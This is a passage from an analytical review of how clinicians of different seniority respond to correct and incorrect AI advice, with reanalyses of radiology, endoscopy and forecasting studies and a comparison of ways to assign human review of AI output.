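These counts depend partly on judgement. In their discussion, Jackson and colleagues give the last total as 16. In a preprint with the same title, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) counted 11 studies in the second row, of which four found that experts followed AI less and seven found no clear relationship. The published version describes a second round of data extraction that the preprint doesn't mention, which may explain the change.

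Five of the ten studies found that experts followed AI less, and none found that they followed it more. If expertise had no effect, and each study had a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding that experts followed AI less, the chance of five or more such findings in ten studies would be under one in 400,000. Unpublished studies could have distorted the count, but probably not enough to explain this result. A better explanation is that the effect is real but modest, or limited to certain tasks, so a typical study has about an even chance of detecting it.

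Clinicians who follow AI less often are not necessarily better at resisting wrong advice, however. Of the 18 studies that measured what clinicians did, whether or not they looked at expertise, eight measured agreement with the AI and seven measured changed answers. Only two measured agreement with incorrect advice. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. This is encouraging, but two of the 34 studies of expertise is very little evidence.

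The review also excludes experiments with fewer than 30 participants, a rule that removed 222 papers at the final stage of selection. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (27 radiologists) and the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues (nine) are too small to qualify. Those two experiments found some of the most striking gaps between novices and specialists, so the clearest results come from smaller studies than the mixed results do.

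An earlier review by Goddard and colleagues, which selected 74 papers from 13,821, named experience with the specific task among the user characteristics that affect automation bias. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a PSQH article on patient safety that draws on their review, describes the evidence on experience as conflicting. Clinicians rely on technology less as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but growing familiarity with the technology can lead them to doubt their instincts and accept wrong information. These findings may not conflict, because the first concerns experience with the task and the second concerns experience with the tool. A radiologist who works with AI throughout a career gains both, and they could have opposite effects on how much the radiologist relies on it.

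Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, focused on the task more than the person. They compared healthcare research with human factors research, where the prevailing view was that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. If the difficulty of checking a suggestion matters most, seniority should help only where it makes checking easier. Seniority doesn't always help, since Mosier and colleagues found in one study that more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

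### Who gains from AI among 140 radiologists?

The largest test of individual differences in radiology found that almost nothing in a radiologist's career predicted who would benefit from AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without AI. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 possible diagnoses for each patient.

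The researchers measured error as the distance between that estimate and a reference probability. For example, if the reference is 60% and a radiologist says 30% alone and 40% with AI, the error falls from 30 points to 20, a gain of 10. Across all diagnoses, the effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4. When they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, it ranged from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6.

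Yu and colleagues tried to predict these differences from three facts about 136 of the radiologists: whether they had more than six years of experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools before. The radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points on average, while the others gained 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated a group that gained 0.47 points from one that lost 0.36. None of the three facts predicted the overall gain on its own.

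The results are stronger evidence against a very good predictor than against a moderately useful one. If the estimates for the two groups are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is about −0.47 to 0.43 points. That interval includes a difference of 0.4, which would be about half of what a perfect predictor could achieve and might be useful to a hospital.

Measured skill was no better a predictor than seniority. When Yu's team measured skill and gain on separate sets of cases, radiologists who made larger errors without AI did not gain significantly more from it. When the team used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about 0.36 points of gain. That relationship was due to chance, which may also explain some of the losses among the best mammogram readers in the study by Povyakalo and colleagues.

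The size of the AI's error mattered more than the radiologists' professional experience. Radiologists gained less from the AI's help when its estimate was further from the reference, both for all diagnoses combined and for half of them individually.

However, this experiment measured overall gain, and two people can gain equally while responding very differently to wrong advice. Suppose a junior corrects ten answers because of good advice and abandons eight correct ones because of bad advice, while a senior corrects four and abandons two. Both gain two correct answers, but the junior makes four times as many harmful switches. Yu's results therefore show that years and specialty are poor predictors of who benefits overall, but not that senior radiologists are as easily misled as junior ones.

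### Skill at the task

Seniority predicts so little partly because it can be a poor measure of skill. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, reports that without AI, junior residents found 56.9% of breast cancers, senior residents 55.4% and consultants 68.5%. The two groups of residents were about equally good at finding cancers, so comparing them would test the effect of rank without testing the effect of skill.

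*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) found little sign that skill predicts resistance better than seniority does, although it should. The researchers asked 18 people with clinical training to mark the medical terms in doctors' notes and link each term to the right entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. The task requires medical knowledge because abbreviations are ambiguous. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

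In the first stage, participants chose which terms to mark, and most of them then saw a list of suggested entries. In the second stage, for most participants, software had already marked many terms and filled in an entry for each term. About 15% of those entries were wrong, and the typical participant accepted 17% of the wrong ones. One participant who had been less accurate than their group's average in the first stage accepted only 8%, while another who had been more accurate than average accepted 58%. There were roughly 50 wrong entries, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

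Levy and colleagues conclude that misplaced trust did not depend on competence, which may be right, but two people are too few to establish it. The researchers also showed some participants marks in the wrong places, such as one that ran across two sentences. Participants who had been more accurate in the first stage kept slightly fewer of these marks, but the correlation (−0.29) was not significant. It appears to come from only five people, too few for anything but a perfect correlation to be significant. Levy and colleagues call the participants clinicians and domain experts, but 14 were medical students and four were medical school graduates. Differences in skill may matter more across a whole profession than within such a similar group.

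The evidence is a little better for errors of omission, because it comes from more participants. People who received notes with some terms already marked found a median of 58% of the harder terms that the software had left for them, compared with 74% for people who started from an unmarked note. The drop in a person's performance was not significantly related to how well they had done before. Participants did not notice the change, and in a survey afterwards, all of them said the existing marks had made the remaining terms easier to find.

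Skilled people still catch a larger share of wrong suggestions because they are more accurate without help. But Levy's results cast doubt on whether they are also less inclined to accept a suggestion without checking it.

### Familiarity with AI

Someone who has used AI for years has had more chances to see it fail, but also more time to get used to trusting it. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found no sign that either effect dominates. They asked 92 radiologists to grade both breasts in 15 mammograms, with a made-up AI suggestion for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong by one or two BI-RADS categories. Radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

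The average error was 0.05 categories among radiologists with little experience with AI or older detection software and 0.06 among those with more. The researchers also found no significant difference by experience reading mammograms.

Radiologists were wrong in 36% of their decisions, so these averages would be at least 0.36 if every wrong grade counted as an error of at least one category. They are much smaller, apparently because the researchers counted grades that were too high as positive and grades that were too low as negative, so the two partly cancelled out. Radiologists graded 20% of the breasts too high and 16% too low. If each error were one category, the average would be 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, close to the published figures. On this measure, a group that made many errors in both directions could score as well as one that made none.

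The spread of the errors is more informative. When the average error is close to zero, the standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical error. It was 0.83 categories in one group and 0.84 in the other, so the two groups seem to have been about equally accurate overall. But these figures combine 22 right suggestions with eight wrong ones, so they can't show whether one group resisted the wrong ones better. The experienced group was probably also small, since 71% of the radiologists had never used such software.

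Some detailed results hint that regular practice at reading mammograms helped. No radiologist who read more than 50 a week gave too high a grade when the AI's suggestion was too low or when working without the AI. Yet correct grades despite wrong advice were proportionally most common among both the busiest readers and those who read fewer than five a week. The researchers examined many such patterns without planning to in advance, so none of them proves much.

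Knowing more about AI hasn't clearly helped clinicians elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which it did not affect the quality of their decisions and another in which it made their decisions worse. Clinicians who were more familiar with AI also rated it as more useful.

Attitudes and confidence have been better predictors than knowledge. Jackson and colleagues report that in 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' attitudes before they used the AI were related to how readily they accepted its recommendations. In two studies, less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. But scepticism may also lead people to reject good advice, and it seems hard to instil. Rezazade Mehrizi's team showed some radiologists a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, and those radiologists made no fewer errors than the rest.

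### Learning from results

Clinicians might also learn to distrust an AI by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians (105 and 118), who averaged more than ten years of experience. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately found out whether the patient had recovered.

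The classification was meaningless because both types of patient responded identically. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Physicians then rated, from 0 to 100, how effective the drug was for each type of patient.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct answer |
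|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment choices made the AI's classification look correct. They treated about 27 of the 30 patients in the "highly sensitive" group and 17 of the 30 in the other. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients would have recovered in the first group and 14 in the second, so a physician who remembered only how many recovered would think the classification had been confirmed. To detect the error, the physician had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients, but had left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

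That excuse is weaker in the second experiment, where about 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered with or without treatment. Physicians left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those recovered anyway. The physicians still rated the useless drug 47 for this group and 68 for the other. Some may have been rating how many treated patients recovered (70%) rather than how much the drug added, but that would not explain the difference between the two groups' ratings.

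Vinas and colleagues had previously found the same pattern among members of the public. The new experiments don't show that physicians are as susceptible as the public, because the researchers didn't test the two groups side by side and, in the earlier study, hadn't described the classification as an AI's. They also didn't examine whether physicians with more years of experience did better.

A cardiologist who knows a drug well could reject an AI's classification because it makes no medical sense, but nobody had such knowledge of the invented disease. The experiments therefore couldn't test the effect of specialist knowledge, but they could test whether general medical training helps people notice that results contradict an AI. It didn't help enough. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors trained in clinical research might do better, since most physicians learn to follow established classifications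 unless they have a strong reason not to. They also acknowledge that trusting the AI could be a reasonable response to an unfamiliar disease, though this is less convincing for the last few patients, when participants had already seen results that contradicted the AI.

In practice, clinicians usually get feedback more slowly than this, and sometimes they get none. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a woman's cancer, for example, another hospital may diagnose it and the radiologist may never find out. Years of working with AI therefore won't necessarily teach a clinician when to distrust it.

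### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers design their experiments. Some choices hide a real advantage of expertise, while others exaggerate it.

Small groups can do both. Many of the reader studies have only two to five people at some levels of experience. Suppose that seniors catch 15 percentage points more of the AI's errors than juniors do, and that people at the same level vary with a standard deviation of 14 points, the figure Levy and colleagues found for accepting wrong entries. With three readers per level, the observed gap is statistically significant only if it is at least

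$$2.78 \times 14 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 32 \text{ points},$$

where 2.78 is the threshold for groups this small. Most such experiments would miss the real advantage, and any that detected it would report a gap at least twice as large as the true one. With 30 readers per level, a gap of about 7 points would be enough. Researchers who treat every reading as independent get significant results more easily, but some of those results will reflect one unusual reader.

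Juniors may also vary more among themselves than seniors do. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a review of chest imaging studies, gives this as a reason why studies sometimes find no significant effect among less experienced readers.

The different meanings of "expert" mostly hide the effect of skill. If skilled readers catch 60% of the AI's errors and unskilled readers 30%, and 70% of seniors and 40% of juniors are skilled, then seniors will catch 51% and juniors 42%. The 30-point gap between skilled and unskilled readers shrinks to 9 points between ranks. But the gap will be larger in an experiment that compares subspecialists with students, or doctors with the public, than among the qualified staff a hospital can choose from.

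High rates of planted errors probably exaggerate experts' advantage. In the mammography experiments by Dratsch and by Rezazade Mehrizi, about 30% of the suggestions were wrong. An expert who recognises eight errors in one session will soon distrust the system and check everything more carefully, while a novice who recognises three has less reason to. If the AI in a clinic is wrong on 2% of cases, the expert might read 600 scans before meeting as many errors as Dratsch's radiologists met in 40, and may have forgotten the early ones by then. A high error rate could also make novices suspicious and narrow the gap, but only if they recognise the errors.

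The measured effect of expertise also depends on how researchers count errors. Combining responses to right and wrong advice can hide an expert's resistance to the wrong advice, and studies that don't measure how reviewers perform without AI tend to exaggerate differences in how much reviewers defer to it.

The effect of laboratory conditions is harder to predict. With no patient at risk, people have less reason to check a suggestion, which could hide an advantage that experts get from careful checking. But participants also usually work without interruptions and with an AI they have just started using. Experts may check less in a busy clinic, after years with the same software, than they did in the experiment. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and only one, which lasted two weeks, followed how clinicians' decisions with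 AI changed over time.

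## Do experts lose by rejecting correct advice?

Experts sometimes lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice, but there is little evidence that they lose more than novices do. How much accuracy they lose depends on how often they are wrong without the AI and how often it could have helped.

### Endoscopists who kept their own diagnosis

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Endoscopists check for early growths with a camera on a tube and miss more than 20% of them. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on the diagnostic performance of endoscopists*, Mendel, Palm and colleagues (2024) asked 22 endoscopists to judge 96 videos with and without AI. Six were experts who had each removed at least 30 such growths, and the other 16 were gastroenterologists with less experience of the condition.

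The AI alone was right on 81.3% of the videos. The experts were right on 71.5% without it and 72.7% with it. The non-experts' accuracy rose from 68.6% to 75.5% on the videos they watched first without AI.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, went through the same trial decision by decision. (They describe four experts and 18 non-experts, but their counts fit the original six and 16, with 47 videos each.)

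| AI | First diagnosis | Diagnosis with AI | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 178 | 451 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 5 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 16 | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 41 | 113 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 13 | 37 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 23 | 56 |

Roser and colleagues report that examiners disregarded correct suggestions in 16% of cases. That is 165 of all 1,034 decisions, or 19% of the 880 in which the AI was right. The rate was nearly the same for experts, who ended up wrong after 46 of 240 correct suggestions (19.2%), and non-experts, who ended up wrong after 119 of 640 (18.6%).

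The paper nevertheless concludes that experts were significantly more likely to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one despite correct advice, and that non-experts were significantly more likely to correct a wrong one (p = 0.042 for both). These appear to be the same result. When the AI was right, experts changed 21 diagnoses, five of them for the worse, and non-experts changed 76, six of them for the worse. A chi-squared test on those numbers gives p = 0.042. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives about 0.056. Neither test accounts for the possibility that one or two experts made most of the five changes.

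Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, is also an odd explanation for the paper to give for those five changes. The endoscopists chose between only two diagnoses, so when an expert and the AI were both right, they agreed. An expert who then switched was abandoning a diagnosis that the AI supported. A second look at the video seems a more likely cause. So does a misplaced mark, because the original trial counted a growth as found only if the endoscopist also marked the right spot for a biopsy.

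The experts lost more accuracy by failing to correct their own errors. When the AI was right, they corrected 16 of their 57 wrong diagnoses (28%), while non-experts corrected 70 of 183 (38%). At the non-experts' rate, the experts would have got about six more videos right, or one per expert. Even this difference could be due to chance, since the rough 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points in the experts' favour to 24 points in the non-experts'.

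The experts' reluctance to take advice didn't visibly protect them from wrong advice either. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 5 of their 18 correct diagnoses (28%), and non-experts abandoned 15 of 52 (29%).

Confidence may explain some of the reluctance. The experts were consistently more confident than the non-experts, although their first diagnoses were right only slightly more often (71% against 68%). Dislike of the software is a less likely explanation, because the experts rated it easier to use than the non-experts did. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't give a specific reason for ignoring the AI and said it "did not feel right".

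Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust in the AI would have produced about 16% more correct assessments, but this figure leaves out the correct answers the endoscopists would have lost. Copying every suggestion would have fixed 165 wrong answers but lost the 55 right ones they gave when the AI was wrong. The net gain would have been 110 decisions, or 10.6 percentage points, which is still more than the 5.8 points they gained by using the AI as an adviser.

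### Forecasters who discounted everyone

Logg (2019) tested whether professionals discount software in particular or advice in general. Seventy US national security professionals and 301 lay people estimated the probabilities of three events and a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice and could revise their answers, but some participants believed the advice came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people.

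Lay people gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either source. Their average weight of advice was below the 0.3 typical in such research. This average includes estimates of the man's weight and a forecast of Tesla's car deliveries, on which Logg expected the professionals to feel no more expert than anyone else. The formula for combining two estimates implies that a more accurate person should give advice less weight, but that can't justify discounting advice on subjects outside one's expertise.

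Professionals and lay people made about equally accurate forecasts when they thought the advice came from people, but lay people did better when they thought it came from an algorithm. Logg concludes that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring good advice.

The advice wasn't uniformly good, though. Logg scored forecasts with the Brier score, which for an event that either happens or doesn't is

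$$2 \times (\text{forecast probability} - \text{outcome})^2 ,$$

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| A Western government imposes sanctions over a cyber attack in 2016 | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
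| The UK triggers its exit from the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The average is 0.68, so someone who copied the advice would have done worse than someone who answered 50% every time. Moving partway towards the advice could still have helped people whose own forecasts were further off. But the professionals were right to resist the advice on sanctions. The experiment is better evidence that they discount advice than that they reject correct advice.

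Business forecasters seem to have the same habit. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites a survey of 149 professional forecasters in fields such as banking and manufacturing, many of whom didn't use algorithms or gave them too little weight. In another survey, of 240 firms, those that used algorithms made fewer forecasting errors, though they may have differed in other ways too.

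### When the AI contradicts a physician

Advice can correct a mistake only if it contradicts the person who made it. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020) studied how physicians respond to contradictory advice by asking them to think aloud. The physicians used a scan, a table of lung measurements and an AI recommendation to decide whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease. Each physician saw one correct and one incorrect recommendation.

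The first experiment involved 47 novices, who were medical students or in their first year of clinical work. Correct AI advice contradicted the first impressions of eight novices, and at least four of them, or half, changed their minds. Incorrect advice contradicted the correct first impressions of 36, and at least 12 of them, or a third, gave up the right answer.

When the AI contradicted them, some physicians rechecked the scan and the measurements. Others relied on their confidence in the AI or in themselves. One novice reasoned that it would be stupid not to believe a system that had learned the task. An expert can make the opposite mistake by trusting long experience without looking again. Jussupow and colleagues found that wrong decisions often came from relying on such beliefs or from searching the data superficially.

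In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) also tested 12 radiologists with an average of about nine years' experience. They reported that experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. But each radiologist received only one correct recommendation. If these recommendations contradicted the radiologists' first diagnoses as often as they contradicted the novices', the finding about contradictions rests on two or three cases.

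### Giving experts less advice

Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether confident people would accept more advice if the AI offered it less often. They gave 455 online participants eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch. The AI always recommended a good option.

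For about half of the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle decisions. The instructions said the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, but the researchers chose those two decisions at random. They then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
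|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, though the 5-point fall among the less confident could be due to chance. "Expert" here means roughly the top quarter in self-rated financial skill. How well people chose without advice did not predict how they responded to the AI's silence, so their response apparently depended on how good they thought they were.

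Some refusals did no harm, because participants who had already chosen one good option often saw the AI recommend the other. The clearer evidence comes from self-rated experts whose first choice was bad. When the AI always gave advice, their acceptance of it fell from 56.7% early on to 41.4% later. When it sometimes gave none, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Participants never learned whether the AI had been right, so bad results can't have caused the drop.

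Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the fall to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. Self-rated experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes declined (2.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.6). But the researchers estimate that the lower effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference.

Self-rated experts may also have rejected advice partly because the AI contradicted them needlessly. On two decisions, the AI that always gave advice told participants to choose the other good option, even if their own choice was already good. The researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement later accepted less advice, but they had few self-rated experts to test this on.

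Because the advice was never wrong, the experiment can't show whether experts who became more receptive would also have accepted more of an AI's mistakes.

### What does rejecting advice cost?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these gains and losses combine. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and advises two people:

| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 70% | 90% |
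| Own errors corrected when the AI is right | 60% | 30% |
| Right answers abandoned when the AI is wrong | 40% | 15% |

To keep the calculation simple, nobody corrects their own error when the AI is wrong, and nobody abandons a right answer when the AI is right. Each person is also equally accurate unaided on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $b$ the person's unaided accuracy, $f$ the share of errors corrected and $h$ the share of right answers abandoned. Then

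$$\text{aided accuracy} = a\,[\,b + (1-b)f\,] + (1-a)\,b\,(1-h) .$$

Out of 1,000 cases, the junior would get 700 right alone. With the AI, the junior corrects 162 errors and abandons 28 right answers, for a total of 834, or about 83%. The senior would get 900 right alone. With the AI, the senior corrects 27 errors and abandons 13 or 14 right answers, and so gets about 91% right.

The junior gains about 13 percentage points and the senior only about 1, much as residents gained more than neuroradiologists when AI helped them find aneurysms. But the junior catches only 42% of the AI's errors (0.7 × 0.6), while the senior catches about 77% (0.9 × 0.85). Of the AI's 100 errors, 58 get past the junior and 23 or 24 get past the senior. The junior with AI is also less accurate than the AI alone, which would be right 900 times.

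If the AI becomes less accurate and neither person changes how they respond to it, the results are as follows.

| AI accuracy | Junior with AI | Change from working alone | Senior with AI | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | +15.7 points | 92% | +2.2 points |
| 90% | 83% | +13.4 points | 91% | +1.4 points |
| 80% | 79% | +8.8 points | 90% | −0.3 points |
| 70% | 74% | +4.2 points | 88% | −2.0 points |
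| 60% | 70% | −0.4 points | 86% | −3.6 points |

The senior would do better without the AI once its accuracy falls below about 82%, while the junior benefits from it down to about 61%. The senior starts with more right answers and has fewer errors to fix, so even rare switches from right to wrong answers soon outweigh the corrections. But the junior's accuracy depends much more on the AI's. It falls by 4.6 points for every 10-point drop in the AI's accuracy, compared with about 1.7 points for the senior.

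Jussupow and colleagues made a similar calculation from real results. Their novices were right 76.6% of the time without AI advice, 90.5% with correct advice and 54.5% with incorrect advice. An AI that was right 90% of the time would raise their accuracy to about 87%, and they would benefit from any AI that was right more than about 61% of the time. This probably overstates the benefit of advice, because the unaided novices saw only the scan, while those given advice also had the table of measurements, which always pointed to the right diagnosis.

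The Barrett's trial supports two of the simplifications. Endoscopists corrected only 5 of their 84 errors when the AI was wrong, and abandoned only 11 of their 640 correct diagnoses when it was right. But the videos the AI got wrong were harder. Unaided experts were right on 43% of them and 76% of the rest. If the invented senior were right unaided on only 60% of the AI's errors, but still on 90% of all cases, the catch rate would fall from about 77% to 51%. Aided accuracy would barely change, at about 91%, so an overall score could hide this drop.

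In the same calculation, the senior might gain little by simply deferring more. If the senior responded to advice exactly as the junior does, correcting 60% of errors but abandoning 40% of right answers, aided accuracy would rise only from 91.4% to 91.8%, and the catch rate would fall from about 77% to 54%. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, the same change would lower the senior's accuracy from 89.7% to 87.6%. Accuracy with the original AI would reach about 94% if the senior corrected 60% of errors but still abandoned only 15% of right answers, which would require getting better at telling good advice from bad.

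## Who should be assigned to check AI output?

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Based on the evidence on seniority, rank alone doesn't show that someone is competent at catching an AI's errors.

A hospital could have a senior specialist sign off every case, let juniors read cases and call in a senior when they disagree with the AI, send only difficult cases to specialists, or choose reviewers by testing them. With any of these arrangements, it could also require reviewers to record a judgement before seeing the AI's. None of the experiments described so far compared these options directly. Having reviewers record a judgement first and a specialist settle disagreements seems best, but it misses errors that the reviewer and the AI share.

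### A senior signs off every case

Senior reviewers usually catch more of the AI's errors than junior ones, mainly because they read more accurately without the AI. Assigning them to check the output takes a specialist's time on every case, including the easy ones. Specialists also make errors because of the AI, as the experienced mammogram readers did when it missed a cancer.

One large academic health system already works much like this. Residents or fellows may interpret a scan first, and a more senior radiologist reviews and signs the report. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 signing radiologists across 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in the first year of its use and 12% by the second year. When the AI reported no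 clot, they disagreed 2–3% of the time throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or may have started checking it less carefully. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, so most had no follow-up scan in that time to show whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported and others rejected almost none. Their years of experience showed no clear relationship with how often they agreed with the AI, so senior radiologists can differ widely in how readily they approve its findings. A high rejection rate doesn't prove careful checking either. Radiologists who rarely opened the AI's alerts and those who opened them most often both accepted 81% of its reported clots, while those in between accepted 91%.

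A senior may also question an AI's mistake less if a junior has accepted it and signed the report, because it then looks like a colleague's opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed opinions that came from either an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Applying this result to juniors' reports is only a guess, because the experiment didn't test juniors who had used AI, and the AI's errors may simply have been easier to spot.

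*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* warns that automation bias may increase when radiologists are tired or short-staffed. A specialist who has to sign off on everything is more likely to be tired.

### Seniors settle disagreements

Having seniors read only disputed cases saves most of their time. But they will not see cases where the junior and the AI agree on a wrong answer, because those cases are not disputed.

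The last section's calculation, which used an invented junior and senior, shows how large this gap could be. The AI is right in 90% of cases, the junior working alone is right in 70%, and each case has two possible answers. After seeing the AI's suggestions for 1,000 cases, the junior disagrees with 150 of them, and a senior settles those. In another 58 cases, the junior agrees with a wrong suggestion, so no senior reviews them.

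The junior was right about 28 of those 58 cases before seeing the AI's answer. If the hospital calls a senior whenever the junior's first answer differs from the AI's, those 28 cases reach the senior too, and only 30 shared errors remain. The senior's workload rises to 340 cases, because it now also includes 162 in which the junior would have accepted a good correction from the AI.

The table adds the errors that seniors make when they settle disputes.

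| Arrangement | Cases a senior reads | Wrong answers no senior sees | Total wrong if seniors settle 90% of disputes correctly | Total wrong if they settle 75% correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior with AI, no senior | 0 | 166 | 166 | 166 |
| Senior with AI reads everything | 1,000 | 0 | 87 | 87 |
| Senior called when the junior's final answer differs from the AI's | 150 | 58 | 73 | 96 |
| Senior called when the junior's first answer differs from the AI's | 340 | 30 | 64 | 115 |

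If seniors settle 90% of disputes correctly, both forms of escalation produce fewer errors than a senior who reads everything, at a fraction of the cost. But disputed cases are probably harder than average, so seniors may settle fewer than 90% correctly. Using the junior's first answer reduces total errors only if seniors settle more than about 85% of disputes correctly. In this example the AI is right in 270 of the 340 disputes (79%), so a senior who settles 75% of them correctly makes more errors on them than the AI.

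The estimate of 30 shared errors is also optimistic, because people and AI tend to find the same cases hard. If the junior, working alone, were right on only 40% of the cases the AI got wrong, 60 of the AI's errors would never reach a senior, even with the junior's first answer recorded.

The larynx biopsies read by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues show the same problem in real data. A rule that called a specialist whenever the pathologist and the AI disagreed about cancer would have caught none of the 19 misses they shared. Recording the pathologist's first judgement would have helped with at most five of these, in which the pathologist switched from a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one.

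### What breast screening programmes do

Breast screening is a useful test of these arrangements because most countries outside the United States already have two people read each mammogram, as *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* explains. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* evaluated ways of replacing the second reader. In one, the AI counts as the second reader whenever it agrees with the first. Another person reads the mammogram only when they disagree, so nobody else looks at it if both miss a cancer.

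The best evidence that this kind of saving can be safe comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. According to Sánchez, AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. Between screening rounds, cancers were found in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. These include cancers that screening missed, so less human reading doesn't have to mean more missed cancers overall. The figures don't show whether it matters who does the remaining reading.

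A more cautious design hides the AI's output from the first readers. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read each mammogram and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's output. The centre paired readers who had under three years of experience with more experienced ones. If the readers decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers reviewed it again. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a similar extra check at four sites in Hungary.

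Readers who never see the AI's output can't take an unmarked image as a sign that there is no cancer, so this design avoids the errors of omission that experienced mammogram readers made. But it adds work instead of saving it, and it still misses cancers that neither the readers nor the AI detect.

Whatever the design, a hospital can ask seniors to read a random sample of the cases on which the junior and the AI agreed. In the invented example, the junior's first answer matches the AI's in 660 cases, and both are wrong in 30 of them. A 10% sample would contain about three of these errors. Catching three errors would not make patients much safer, but several months of sampling would show how common shared errors are.

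### Judging before seeing the AI

It is less clear that recording a first judgement helps reviewers resist wrong advice. The physicians in Xu's study deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first, but the radiologists in Pesapane's study followed wrong suggestions almost equally often either way. The record itself is a more dependable benefit. A hospital that has a reviewer's first and final answers can call in a senior colleague when the reviewer abandons a first judgement, and can see who does this most often.

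This takes more time because reviewers have to consider each case both before and after seeing the AI's advice. A reviewer in a hurry may also enter a careless first answer. The hospital will then see many AI corrections that seem useful but only fix careless answers, and many disputes that didn't need a senior.

### Sending difficult cases to specialists

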